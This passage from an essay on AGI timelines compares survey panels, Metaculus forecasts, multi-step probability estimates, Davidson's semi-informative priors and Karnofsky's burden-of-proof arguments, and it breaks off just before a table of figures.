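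The panel also has a problem with who replies. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the organizers' own lists, 280 (7%) had completed a round by November 2025. That is about half the response rate of the 2023 Grace survey, though the panel required a much bigger commitment. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied, while the share from top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. The organizers gave more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this, and their main results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for measured traits, so if busy people expect faster progress than people with time for monthly surveys, adjusting for age or employer will not fully reveal the difference.

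Unlike other surveys, the panel can track how individuals change their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes that a crowd's median may move only because different people have joined. Such a change in respondents may have affected Grace's 13-year drop, but it is less likely to affect the panel's shifts if the analysis includes only people who answered both times.

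The panel also makes it possible to separate two kinds of spread. Experts can differ because each of them is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of something different. If X is the quantity they are forecasting, the total variance splits into

Var(X) = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' means

Across the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that the two parts of the spread were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. So about half the spread would remain even if every expert agreed on a central estimate. They also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Like the Grace surveys, these results give little sign that technical knowledge drives the answers.

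### What the panel said about AGI in 2026

The panel first answered a direct question about the year of AGI in its eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question used the Institute's demanding version of AGI, a commercial system that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

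In their conditional forecasts, experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2039 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2065. Without the condition, these work out to roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065, with AGI becoming more likely than not in the late 2050s.

Even the experts' conditional 2050 is later than the 2047 from Grace's 2023 survey, although HLMI also includes physical work and the panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The mix of professions is unlikely to explain the later date, because forecasts differ little between professions. A long, exact definition may make people think of everything that has to go right, including the occupations that are hard to automate and the price.

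The Institute's question may also push the date back, because it asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. A similar question in the first round had already drawn criticism. The Institute asked which of three scenarios for AI progress the panel would choose in 2030 as the best match for events, then presented the answers, such as 23% for "rapid" progress, as the probability of each scenario. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these answers were forecasts of the panel's opinion rather than of AI, and that respondents had probably misread a long and complicated question. The Institute reworded its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but held that the main findings stood.

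The 2050 date is, strictly, a date for a consensus that AGI has arrived, which could come some years after AGI itself. Checking a system against every office occupation would take time, and a cautious majority might not agree until long after the system had met the definition. The Institute can reasonably defend using a vote on the grounds that it gives a definite answer where no measurement exists.

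Since the question was new, the answers can't show whether predicted AGI dates had changed. The Institute did measure change on a question it had also asked nine months earlier, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than a point. The superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much as the experts', which more than halved the gap between the groups.

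In 2022, anyone who expected a long wait for AGI could cite superforecasters against the experts, because superforecasters thought AGI by 2050 was less than half as likely as the experts did. By 2026 they could no longer be cited this way, since they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

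Even these forecasts soon began to look low. Both groups expected the longest such task at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours long. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a model had reached three hours and six minutes. Todd thinks that over the 18 months to October 2026 superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

### Metaculus and its earlier dates

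Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a scored record. Forecasts on its two best-known AGI questions give far earlier dates than the panel. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the easier test. One system must pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, average at least 90% on a large set of expert questions, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

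In the second half of 2026, the median on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weak test and November 2030 for the harder one, with the middle half of the probability for the harder test falling between March 2028 and October 2036. A year earlier, the median for the harder test was 2033. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records it as September 2032 in March 2026, so most of the shift came after that. Changes of a few months mean little, because the median moved from October 2033 to June 2033 during October 2025, but a shift of nearly three years in about twelve months is harder to dismiss.

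Much of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from differences in the questions. Metaculus requires only one successful demonstration of the model car, and nobody has to sell the system or keep its price down. A machine could pass all four tests and still do poorly at other work, such as tax law. But the Metaculus question is harder in at least one way, because it requires a robot and the panel's doesn't. The panel also answered in the spring, before the later part of the shift in the Metaculus forecast.

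The 2022 tournament shows that definitions can't be the whole explanation. Hadshar points out that its "advanced AI" question was harder than the weak Metaculus test and easier than the strong one. Metaculus users at the time expected the weak test to be passed in 2028 and the strong one in 2040, so they would presumably have put the tournament's milestone somewhere between. The superforecasters put it at 2060, 20 years later than the Metaculus date for the harder strong test. That gap must be due to differences in the forecasters or their methods. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AGI probably follow AI closely and may have been drawn to the subject because they expect AGI soon.

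Forecasters with strong records also disagreed with one another. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team that has won several competitions, gave AGI by 2030 a 31% chance. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had settled on 1%. Samotsvety's milestone was a difficult Turing test, while the tournament's was Bostrom's approval, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Neither difference seems enough to explain a thirtyfold gap, so people who want to rely on practised forecasters still have to decide which ones to trust.

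AI systems may soon complicate the choice further. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, at a small fraction of the cost and time. Researchers still don't know how quickly that success fades on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if some event occurred. It has also been unclear since 2022 how well human superforecasters' success carries over to questions about AGI.

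## The view that short timelines must overcome a strong presumption against them

Some sceptics start from how rarely the world changes greatly within a few years, rather than from surveys or forecasting panels. If a change as large as AGI happens once a century on average, the chance of one in any given five years is about 5%, and only strong evidence could raise that to 50%. The same assumption gives a 63% chance of such a change within a hundred years, so someone can hold a strong presumption against AGI by 2031 and still expect it this century.

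Technology projects also tend to take longer than the people running them expect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, recall that in 2016 several car companies promised highly automated self-driving cars by 2021. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who develops AI for the drug company GSK, predicted at the time that the cars would fail to handle unusual situations on the road, and the companies missed their date. Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, says AI scientists have long been overconfident about the pace of progress. He grants that sceptics have also been overconfident about what AI would not achieve.

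A persuasive story is weak evidence for an extreme conclusion. A detailed account of how AGI arrives by 2030 convinces people partly because each event leads naturally to the next, yet every added event makes the account less likely. If it has five events, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. A good writer could produce an equally convincing account in which AGI arrives in 2060.

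### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, which they entered in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Their milestone, "transformative AGI", is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they put at $25 an hour. Sanders thinks AGI in a looser sense is far more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI.

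They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If all ten really are necessary, the rule for combining them is exact:

P(all ten) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(E₁₀ | E₁, …, E₉)

The table gives their estimates, followed by two recalculations that make every step more likely by reducing its chance of failure.

| Step | Original estimate | Failure cut by a quarter | Failure cut by half |
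|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 60% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 93% | 95% |
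| No derailment by war | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.9%** | **12%** |

In the original version, the five technical steps multiply to 1.06% and the five derailment steps to 37.7%:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.0106

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.377

0.0106 × 0.377 = 0.004

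Halving the chance of failure at every step makes the overall probability thirty times larger, so modest disagreements about each step produce a huge disagreement about the overall probability. For ten equally likely steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, each would need a probability of about 93%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities will almost certainly get a low number. Sanders denies that 0.4% reflects great confidence. He says the product is small because he is unsure about every step. In his view, people with short timelines are making the confident claim, because they must think every step very likely.

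The low figure also depends heavily on the deadline. The paper gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. When a reader asked about 2053, Sanders offered a rough guess of 3%, over seven times the figure for 2043, because ten more years would leave time to build chip factories, gather training data and recover from setbacks.

### Whether the steps should be multiplied

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to the method in an exchange with Sanders. He compared it to saying that the sum of five random quantities has a 1 in 32 chance of being above its average, because each of the five has to be above its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value in one quantity can make up for a low value in another.

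Multiplying the probabilities of separate advances can understate the chance of AGI. Suppose AGI becomes affordable once computing is 10,000 times more effective than today, and better chips and better software each have a 50% chance of improving it at least 100-fold. If the two gains are independent, the chance that both reach 100-fold is 25%. But a 1,000-fold gain from software would make up for a gain of only 10-fold from chips. If the uncertainty about each gain is also symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance of reaching 10,000-fold overall is 50%.

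Sanders replied that the paper uses conditional probabilities, which is a good answer to the worry that the steps are correlated. If progress in algorithms makes a boom in chip factories more likely, the estimate for chips can include that, and the paper's 46% is much higher than it would have been without the condition. But Christiano pointed out that conditioning doesn't help when success at one step can make up for failure at another. In the example above, the chance of a 100-fold gain in software is still 50% once chips have had theirs, so the product is still 25%.

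Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for some of this. They considered a wide range of computing needs, including those of AI much more efficient than the brain, and Christiano conceded that part of his criticism of the cost step had been unfair. They also say that they kept the steps general to avoid ruling out other routes to AGI. They acknowledge only one strong assumption, that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories.

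The derailment steps are harder to defend. Wars and depressions usually delay a technology rather than prevent it, so Christiano would treat them as adjustments to the other estimates. Sanders answered that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, which is much higher than the chance of peace. The paper has no step for war speeding up AI development, though another reader pointed out that a war over Taiwan might do so and guessed that the chance of this was 20%.

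Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls the general mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen. One reader defended the method by pointing to online businesses, which predict sales fairly well by multiplying together the shares of visitors who complete each step towards a purchase. But a shopper has to complete every step, while AI developers may be able to make up for weakness in one area with strength in another.

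### What has happened to the ten steps since 2023

The clearest new evidence is about running costs, the step with the lowest estimate, 16%. Wiblin describes an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research of the software tasks that METR uses to test AI. In that analysis, AI costs about 3% as much as a person on tasks it completes successfully, and the percentage has not risen as the tasks have become longer. This makes 16% look too low, at least for work on a computer. But Sanders had already said he could accept a computing requirement 10 to 100 times lower, which would raise the estimate for this step by 10 to 20 percentage points and still leave the final result below 1%.

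Learning is a less clear case. Sanders mainly cited self-driving software, arguing that it learns more slowly than a teenager because mistakes on real roads are expensive and simulations are imperfect. In July 2026, Wiblin still counted learning from few examples among the abilities in which AI was much weaker than people.

The news about chips and power has been mixed. Technology companies were on course to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and the world's available computing power was tripling every year. But the number of machines that print the most advanced chips was growing by only 20% a year. Wiblin expects that by 2030 the AI industry will use so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer grow by taking chips from phones and games.

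Regulation may now be a larger obstacle to transformative AGI by 2043 than it was in 2023. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for international tools to manage the speed of AI development, though a deliberate slowdown might end before the 2040s.

If a reader is impressed enough by recent AI to treat the first three steps as certain, the probabilities of the other seven still multiply to about 10%. Much of the remaining doubt is about robots and factories, and Christiano and Sanders disagree about how much advances in AI would help with those. Christiano thinks that powerful AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, and that automated research would soon improve the bodies too. Sanders points out that many people around the world would happily control a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any company employs them to do so. If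 human intelligence isn't enough to make today's robots useful, human-level AI may not be enough either.

### Erdil's case for a wait of decades

Ege Erdil doubts short timelines but still expects AI to transform the economy. In 2023, he argued for longer timelines against Cotra and Kokotajlo. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. This milestone is easier to reach than transformative AGI because it doesn't require robots.

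People who expect AGI within a few years often say that AI has come a long way in five years and has little further to go. Erdil asks which trend they are extending. No test measures how close AI is to automating remote work, and the share of the US economy that goes to workers has changed so slowly that extending it gives a timeline of a century or more. He prefers the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, because the company reports it every quarter and sells to large technology companies and other buyers of data-centre chips as well as AI laboratories.

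To find the revenue that would correspond to full automation, Erdil starts with the roughly $7.4 trillion a year that Americans earn in jobs that people can do from home. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so that revenue would have to double seven to eight times to reach $20 trillion. At the growth rate of the time, that would take seven or eight years.

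Erdil doesn't expect growth to stay so fast. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take some 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He thinks that is far too slow, and settles on a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the seventh takes more than eight, and all seven take about 26. He gives full automation within ten years a 30% chance, which is roughly the chance he gives that this slowdown doesn't happen.

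Revenue has since grown faster than this argument implies. In the six months to July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose at an annualized rate of 700%, or three doublings a year. Computing power was only tripling each year, so these companies were probably earning more per chip. Erdil had seen no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically before AI automated much of the economy. But six months of growth at two companies can't show that the trend will last for eight years, and the limits on chip production are a good reason to expect a slowdown eventually.

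### Software, hardware and Moravec's paradox

Many short timelines depend on a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own software without waiting for more chips. Erdil doubts this could go far. A researcher's job includes a lot of messy work besides writing code, so it may be about as hard to automate as other remote work. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and they need a lot of it to test some of the best ideas, which work only at large scale.

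A simple model shows how the need for experiments could limit the speedup from AI. Suppose progress depends equally on thinking (L) and computing power (K), so its speed is proportional to √L × √K. If AI makes thinking four times more productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress only doubles in speed. Sanders makes much the same argument about a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity. But nobody knows whether this formula is right, or whether it holds when the amount of thinking rises a thousandfold. Erdil himself calls his arguments on this point "not very strong". In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, software progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

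There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A doubling is far short of a tenfold speed-up, and because Anthropic's supply of chips has also grown, the estimate does not show how far software progress could go without more chips.

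Erdil's remaining argument concerns the cost of running AI. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often very hard for machines, while arithmetic is trivial for them. Evolution had a long time to make the brain efficient at seeing and moving, but almost none to do the same for arithmetic. Erdil infers that AI's advantage will shrink as it reaches the tasks that brains do well. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as researching and writing a report.

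On this view, AI will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. Erdil estimates that a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By that estimate, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in the world at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about four million people. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This is a second argument for his median of 20 years.

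Redwood's figure of 3% counts against this argument, since AI kept its cost advantage as the tasks became longer. But Redwood's tasks were mostly well-specified software work, and Moravec's paradox suggests AI would struggle with other kinds of work. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain. Christiano reads Allyn-Feuer and Sanders as putting the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure. If Erdil is right, their cost step should be much easier to meet than they thought.

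### How Erdil's forecast has changed

Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that as of late November Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, compared with about 2045 for remote work in the 2025 essay. If "full automation" includes physical work, his estimate has moved earlier by more than five years.

Erdil's view of software has changed more. He now gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will set off an explosive improvement in software within three years. In 2025 he gave a similar event about a 10% chance within ten years. Averaged over each period, the new estimate is roughly three to seven times as high per year, although he didn't define the event in exactly the same way. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. Both agreed that even Erdil's estimate is high enough that society needs a plan.

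### Who owes the evidence

A sceptic can put the burden of proof on anyone who forecasts AGI within about five years. Such forecasts rely heavily on AI's scores in coding, mathematics and science. Psychologists must show that an intelligence test predicts job performance before they use it for that purpose. By the same standard, a forecaster who infers from coding scores that AI will soon match people at everything needs evidence that high scores in coding carry over to other tasks. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects in April.

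The best reply is that weaknesses in the case for a short wait are not evidence for a long one. Christiano wrote in March 2026, in a statement that Wiblin quotes, that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". He described forecasters as "flying blind" and said that a wait of one to four years was consistent with existing trends. A few years earlier, a sceptic could point to measurable abilities in which AI was far behind people. Without such measures, the presumption against AGI arriving soon has to rest mainly on how rarely great changes happen, and the strength of that argument depends on which past changes a person counts.

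Christiano's reply justifies taking short timelines seriously, but someone with little evidence about when AGI will arrive has no strong grounds for expecting it soon either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks it is clearly a mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, yet he puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He warns that when progress speeds up further progress, a small error about the rate of acceleration can produce a large error in the predicted date.

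## The view that forecasts of AI this century carry no extraordinary burden

Anyone who argues that the world rarely changes much has to decide how much history to look at and what counts as a change. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, worked through several ways of doing this and concluded that none of them puts an extraordinary burden of proof on forecasts of transformative AI this century. He was defending his own forecast, which gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

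### Turning "too wild" into a prior

Karnofsky himself at first thought such forecasts were wild and needed very good arguments. He suspects this reaction usually comes from a simple comparison that gives a low prior, such as comparing a new startup to all the startups that never became Google.

A comparison is easier to debate than a feeling that a forecast is too wild, because people can ask whether the comparison is relevant and how low a probability it implies. Karnofsky thinks the history of AI hype adds little to the burden of proof, and he spends most of his essay on the number of centuries, the age of AI research and the pace of economic growth.

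### Few centuries can be the most important one

The comparison that used to trouble Karnofsky most concerns the claim that this is the most important century, which is a larger claim than that transformative AI will arrive in it. He thinks that if transformative AI comes this century, there is at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over could build a stable, galaxy-wide civilization that lasts for billions of years. These numbers give a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, depending on what "important" means.

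Only one century can be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so a century picked at random has at best a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky answers that ours is not a century picked at random. If people or their descendants have billions of years ahead of them, we live near the very beginning, which makes it more plausible that our time is unusually important. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun exploring the solar system. He therefore thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that someone will launch a galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100 centuries, or 1 in 1,000 per century if spread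 evenly.

Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% takes evidence that favours the claim by a factor of roughly 180 to 430, and Karnofsky accepts that a burden remains. He adds that the present is unusual in other ways. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and he calculates that it can't keep growing at today's rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If the most important century has to fall within this period of growth, each century in it has, on average, a little over a 1% chance of being the one. The evidence would then need to favour the claim by a factor of only 14 to 35, but a sceptic doesn't have to grant that assumption.

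This comparison is less of a problem for forecasts of AI than for Karnofsky's larger claim. AI could change the world this century as much as the industrial revolution did, and later centuries could still bring bigger changes. When a reader made a similar point, Karnofsky agreed that the two claims are different.

The two claims are still linked. By Karnofsky's estimates, transformative AI would lead to the galaxy-wide outcome at least a quarter of the time. Someone who accepts that but gives the outcome only a 1 in 1,000 chance this century can't give transformative AI more than a 4 in 1,000 chance. A reader who finds the galaxy-wide civilization too wild can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the figure of at least a quarter, which is much more speculative than the claim that AI will learn to do research.

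Karnofsky also objects that comparisons like this one are too general. Presumably some people, at some time, will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any rule that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a good objection to someone whom no evidence could persuade, but a weaker one to someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and is willing to revise it.

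### What 65 years of failure show

A prior for AGI itself has to come from something closer to AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The person has since learned only how much time, research and computing power have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

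He starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's sunrise problem. Suppose you know nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past d days. Laplace's rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (d + 1) / (d + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

For AGI, each year without success is like another sunrise. At the end of 2021 there had been 65 such years since 1956, so the chance of one more was 66/67. The chance of 15 more, which would take us to the end of 2036, was

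66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 66/81

This leaves 15/81, or about 19%, for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks 19% is much too high, because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of success in the very first year. It would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, yet ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. He therefore replaces the 50% with a smaller first-year chance, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next m years after n failed ones is

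m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's preferred value is 300, which gives

15 / (299 + 65 + 15) = 4%

His own figures are 20% and 4.2%, because he wrote a year earlier and counted 64 failed years and 16 to come.

With N at 2, the prior odds of AGI by 2036 are 15 to 66, so a forecaster needs evidence favouring it by about 4 to 1 to reach an even chance. With N at 300, the prior odds are 15 to 364, and the evidence must favour it by about 24 to 1. Both ratios are far below the million to one facing the founder who claims to have the next Google.

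### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

The result depends heavily on N, and Davidson admits that his arguments for choosing it are fairly weak. He looks at four groups of comparable events. The one he finds most informative is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. His cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to N = 300.

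The other groups give somewhat higher figures. If history contains two technological changes as large as AGI, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1 in 130, since other things could also cause such a change. Well-known mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, though Davidson doubts that they are much like AGI. He also checks that his method wouldn't predict too many revolutions at once. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and fewer than one is likely to arrive every 20 years, the first-year chance for each should be below 1 in 100. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for AGI's first-year chance.

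One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2022 explanation of the model, called the model "useless" because there was no clear-cut first trial and so no sensible probability to give it. The model also assumes that AI research had the same chance of success in 1957 as it does now, which Davidson agrees is unrealistic. He tested versions in which AGI requires many steps in sequence, and in which the chance starts near zero and rises. When he kept the chance of success within the first century the same, these versions agreed with the simple one to within a factor of about two after 50 years. It also helps to ask what chance a sensible person in 1956 would have given to success within a century, rather than in the first year. That question is meaningful, even if people will answer it differently.

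The model is more convincing as an answer to a common argument for long timelines, that researchers have failed for decades and so will probably keep failing. With N at 300, the chance of success was 4.8% for the first 15 years and, after 65 years of failure, is 4.0% for the next 15. The failures barely lower the estimate because someone who expected AGI to be hard would not have expected it by 2021. To reach a much lower estimate, one must have believed before the research began that AGI would take many centuries.

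Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from about 4% to about 3%. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, and Davidson gives less weight to years with fewer people, less growth or less progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 therefore count for only 140 to 220 modern years.

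### Counting researchers and computing power

Years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counts a new attempt each time the total researcher-years spent on AI grow by 1%, so a year contains more attempts when the field is growing faster. The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson estimates growth in AI at about 11% a year, based on the number of published papers, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field.

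In the formula, his 64 failed years become about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40:

40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8%

The faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future chances. But past failures have little effect when N is 300, so the probability roughly doubles.

Davidson's remaining measure is the computing power used to train the largest AI system. The price of computing power fell about a hundred-billion-fold between 1956 and 2020, and he expected a further hundredfold fall by 2036. He also expected developers to spend much more. Training GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, cost about $4.6 million, and he considered spending of between $100 million and $100 billion on the largest training run by 2036. This measure gives about 15%. Part of the increase comes from versions of the model that assume serious attempts began only when computing power approached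 that of the brain, which leaves few failures to count.

His estimate of 8% by 2036 combines the three measures. He starts with equal weight on each and 10% on AGI being impossible, then reduces the weight of any version that gave a high probability of AGI before 2020. More cautious and more aggressive choices give 1% and 18%. The $100 million low end of his spending range now looks obsolete, given how much technology companies already spend on AI infrastructure.

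### The distance to Karnofsky's forecasts

Karnofsky describes Davidson's probabilities as lower than his own, "but not much lower". That description is accurate for 2036 but much less so for later dates.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Davidson's central prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Davidson's range | 1–18% | 3–25% | 5–35% |
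| Evidence needed to get from the central prior to the forecast | 1.3 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

Karnofsky's earliest date needs the least evidence because he gives it only a low probability, though it sounds like his boldest claim. His forecasts for later dates depend on evidence that Davidson deliberately left out, including a survey of AI researchers and Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors.

In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco checked whether his forecasts followed from these reports. They found the forecasts broadly consistent with the reports, but noted that Karnofsky never explains how much weight he gave each source. When they combined three of the reports, weighting the more uncertain ones less, Davidson's received only 5% of the weight. The prior therefore contributed little to Karnofsky's forecasts, and served to show that the other evidence had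 little to overcome.

### Economic growth

Economists have a different reason to find these forecasts wild. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. AI that could automate scientific research might raise growth to 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, growth should already be speeding up, but in 2021 it was stagnating in the richest countries. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

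He replies that two centuries are a small part of economic history. Over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated. A larger population has more ideas, and better technology lets the economy feed more people, who have still more ideas. If each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last, even a very long series of doublings can fit into a short period. Suppose the next doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. All future doublings would then take no more than 20 / (1 − 0.75) = 80 years in total. No real economy can double forever, so such a trend must eventually break, but growth could become extremely fast before it does.

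David Roodman fitted a model of this kind to economic history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, another Open Philanthropy report. According to Karnofsky, extending the model forward gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Explosive growth here means more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years.

Roodman himself wants people to read the projection loosely. His model can't fully account for a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution, and researchers still dispute whether the historical data show steady acceleration or separate periods, each with faster growth than the last. People also have fewer children as they become richer, so a larger economy no longer produces a larger population. Machines that replace workers could restore that feedback, but then the projection depends on something very close to the AI it is supposed to make plausible.

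Recent economic growth also counts against this view. One critic told Karnofsky that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s but by only about 3% after it had doubled roughly three more times, whereas earlier in history three doublings normally brought faster growth. Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown was important. He said that from economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%, and that his higher forecast came from evidence about AI. Raising a probability from 5–10% to two-thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18 to 38. The comparison is rough, since AI could be transformative without raising growth to 30%, but it suggests a heavier burden than Davidson's prior does.

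Davidson's later report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), considers both the long acceleration of economic growth and its stability over the last two centuries. It concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible, and that economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century. In some standard economic models, AI that can replace human workers causes explosive growth. This result weakens the objection that such growth is impossible, but it only describes what would happen after the AI arrived, so it gives no reason to expect that AI in any particular decade.

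### This century and this decade

Karnofsky's argument is about whether transformative AI will arrive this century. In an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, he describes these comparisons as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". He adds that he can't see how anyone gets much below a one-third chance, and that he knows of almost no specific arguments for a date after 2100.

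People who disagree with him about the near future support him on this point. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, despite their doubts about 2043, gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave AGI 80%. The lowest estimate is Davidson's 20%, which leaves out everything AI has achieved. With that as the prior, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is enough to raise the probability to one-third.

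The same formula gives a different answer for shorter periods. The evidence needed for an even chance is (N − 1 + n) / m to 1, so halving the number of years doubles the burden. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, which gives these figures:
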